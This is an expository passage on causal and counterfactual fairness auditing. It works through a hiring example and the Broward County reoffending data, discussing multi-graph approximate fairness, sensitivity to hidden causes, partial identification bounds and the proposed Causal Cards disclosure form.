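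Without rules, the audit is almost useless. Adding the correct time order produces a clear finding of unfairness, while forbidding one arrow produces an equally clear finding of fairness. The ban probably led the algorithm to reverse that arrow so that it pointed at the attribute, even though Valério and colleagues had generated the attribute by the equivalent of a coin toss. A narrow interval therefore shows that the graphs give similar results under the rules, not that the rules are right. A company could make itself look fair by adding a single rule.

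For the Broward County records, Valério and colleagues allowed no arrows into race, age or sex, which left 352 possible graphs. A logistic regression that did not use race as an input would have changed 26.5% of its low-risk predictions for White defendants to high-risk if the defendants had been Black, with an interval from 24.5% to 29.1%. For another type of classifier, the two ends of the interval were equal to three decimal places. These intervals assume that there are no hidden variables, which is a strong assumption for data on arrests and convictions.

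### One predictor for several graphs

A company may need a single model but be unable to choose between two causal graphs. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Worlds Collide* why requiring exact fairness under both graphs fails. Each graph adds its own constraints, and with enough graphs, only a model that gives everyone the same prediction can meet them all.

The hiring example shows the problem after only two graphs. Suppose the company wants a linear predictor that removes the effect through $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ whichever way the arrow between experience and test score points. Apart from a constant, every such predictor is a multiple of

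$$0.8T - M + 1.2A$$

A model that rewards test scores must therefore take points off for experience. A third graph with different numbers would usually rule out even that model.

Russell and colleagues therefore accept approximate fairness. A prediction may change by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ when the software replaces a person's record with the counterfactual one. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j \text{average of } \max(0,\ |\Delta_j| - \varepsilon)$$

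where $\Delta_j$ is the change in a person's prediction under causal model $j$. Changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ cost nothing. The analyst raises $\lambda$ until the predictions of nearly everyone, 95% of people in their experiments, stay within the tolerance under every model. When a record does not determine the noise terms exactly, a second setting, $\delta$, allows the change to exceed $\varepsilon$ with a small probability.

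If the hiring company keeps the raters' weights on experience and test score, the best compromise replaces $-3A$ with $+1.4A$, which makes the worst-case change across the two graphs as small as possible. The applicant gets 63.4, and her prediction would change by 2.6 points under either graph. With the raters' equation, it would change by 7 points under the original graph and 1.8 under the reversed one, so the compromise is worse if the reversed graph is correct.

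Russell and colleagues tested the method on law-school grades and on reoffending in Broward County, using two causal models for each dataset. Predictions became less accurate as they tightened the tolerance, but at strict settings the reoffending models still did clearly better than a constant prediction. The method needs counterfactuals only during training, so the company would not have to calculate them for each new applicant.

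A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method does not address where the list of candidate models comes from. That criticism is fair if the company has only data, but it matters less once recruiters and applicants have drawn two rival graphs in a workshop. Russell and colleagues also let the models differ over which paths are unfair, for instance because one person thinks students deserve full credit for the hours they studied. This is convenient, but it turns a moral disagreement into a numerical compromise that both sides may reject.

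### Hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the verdict, rather than whether one exists. In the hiring example, $k$ can measure that strength. It is the number of extra points that go with an unexpected year of experience for unrelated reasons, such as motivation. The direct penalty for women is $3 + 2k$ points.

The penalty disappears only if $k = -1.5$, and recruiters can judge whether unusually experienced applicants are likely to be that much weaker in other ways. If they think $k$ lies between -0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is between 2 and 4 points.

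The group's figure of 7 unfair points does not depend on $k$, because this hidden cause moves points between the direct path and the path through experience, and the group marked both as unfair. If a manager objects only to the direct path, the number of unfair points does depend on $k$. How a company labels the paths can therefore affect how much evidence it needs.

Researchers have automated this kind of calculation. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel do so for causal fairness measures in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), with neural networks. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply it to faults in the data instead of hidden confounders, and mostly to criteria that compare groups, such as equalized odds. They consider three faults:

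- The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure how good its employees are.
- The data leave out part of the population, such as people whose loan applications the bank refused.
- The organisation's other policies influence the outcome. A bank that charges some customers higher interest makes them more likely to default, for example.

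The auditor draws each fault as part of a causal graph and sets a limit on its size. Software then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure among all the causal models that match the data and stay within those limits. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed 14 standard fairness datasets. All of them had at least one of the faults, and about 60% had all three.

A predictor trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds could still, in the worst case, reach the highest possible value of the unfairness measure if up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing. Passing the test therefore means little unless the auditor knows something about where the errors are. The result does not show that the predictor was probably unfair, because the worst case assumes that the errors fall exactly where they do the most damage. Demographic parity was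 more robust because it does not use the actual outcome.

#### Bounds on effects that data cannot identify

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025), Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim present a method for effects that are not identifiable. It draws thousands of causal models that agree with the graph and the data but differ in their hidden variables, calculates the effect in each model, and reports the middle 95% of the results. To make this possible, they prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce anything a more complicated one could. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough.

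They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high.

| Attribute | Effect | 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race (Black or other) | spurious | +23.5 to +27.7 |
| Age (over or under 30) | direct | -23.5 to +0.1 |
| Sex | indirect | -5.8 to +17.4 |

The interval for race is narrow enough to use, and it covers the whole observed gap of 25 points. The other two intervals leave open whether there is any effect. The interval for race is narrow largely because the graph contains no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are set to zero before any calculation. Rho and colleagues started from FCI's output, removed arrows they considered impossible, and kept a single graph for each attribute. Their method can combine results from several graphs, but these intervals do not reflect uncertainty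 about the graph. The intervals also depend on the starting probabilities the analyst gives to the hidden variables, and more data may not remove that influence when an effect is not identifiable.

Valério and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same court records. Their classifiers did not see race, so changing a defendant's race could alter a prediction only through recorded features such as prior offences. In the graph that Rho and colleagues used, race does not influence prior offences, and hidden common causes explain why the two are correlated. The two studies examine different predictions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But even if both reported narrow intervals, someone who accepts the graph from Valério and colleagues would call a model counterfactually unfair to Black defendants, while someone who accepts the graph from Rho and colleagues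 would call the COMPAS score counterfactually fair.

Rho and colleagues do not consider the score harmless. They argue that a spurious effect should still count as unfair when an algorithm produces the outcome and nobody knows everything that lies on the spurious paths.

### Causal Cards

Even if an analyst knows all these limits, a manager's summary of the result may leave them out. Zanna and colleagues propose that an institution should give a causal claim about fairness no more weight than the evidence supports, a principle they call causal humility. They ask institutions to disclose the assumptions that matter, let others challenge those assumptions, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match their actions to the strength of the evidence and the stakes.

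To put this into practice, they designed the Causal Card, a form with six fields that accompanies the result of an analysis. The hiring company might fill one in as follows.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Rating of job applicants. Of the 9 points that women lose, 7 run along unfair paths. |
| Causal representation | One graph with all six arrows, which recruiters drew and the analyst checked. |
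| Assumptions and omissions | Experience comes before the test. There are no records of motivation or of people who did not apply. |
| Stability and contestability | The figure survives a hidden cause of experience and rating. It would be 1.8 if test scores influenced experience, which the dates rule out, and 9 if $A \to T \to Y$ is unfair. |
| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Governance response | Correct for the 7 points now. Find out within six months why women score lower on the test. |

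Each claim, rather than the graph as a whole, is given a status of stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. There are no numerical thresholds for these. From the same graph, the company could call the claim that women lose 9 points in total stable, because the total doesn't depend on the direction of the arrow between experience and test score.

The card separates the analysis from the decision. Analysts fill in the assumptions, while managers, lawyers and the people affected help decide which paths are acceptable and what to do. A company may act on an uncertain finding, but it must record that it did so and may not later describe the finding as certain. It also may not report "we found no unfair path in this graph" as "the system is fair".

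The company's claim is assumption-sensitive because people disagree about the test, but the single status doesn't show whether the cause is disagreement or weak evidence. Zanna and colleagues insist on keeping these two reasons apart, so the card should probably have a separate line for each. The boundary between the last two statuses is also unclear. In the only published example, on the Adult data, Zanna and colleagues entered "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

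That example demonstrates the cards on one dataset, and nobody has tested them in an audit. It is unclear whether managers would read them, or whether a summary for the board would include the warnings. Filling in the cards takes time and expertise, and there is no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are credible enough to include.

Zanna and colleagues also point out that institutions have reasons to understate uncertainty when they want a system approved and to overstate it when they want to delay a correction. The hiring company could write "unresolved" and leave its ratings unchanged for years. Zanna and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, doubt about serious harm may justify precaution instead of inaction. The last field of the card should therefore also state which ratings applicants will get while the question stays open.
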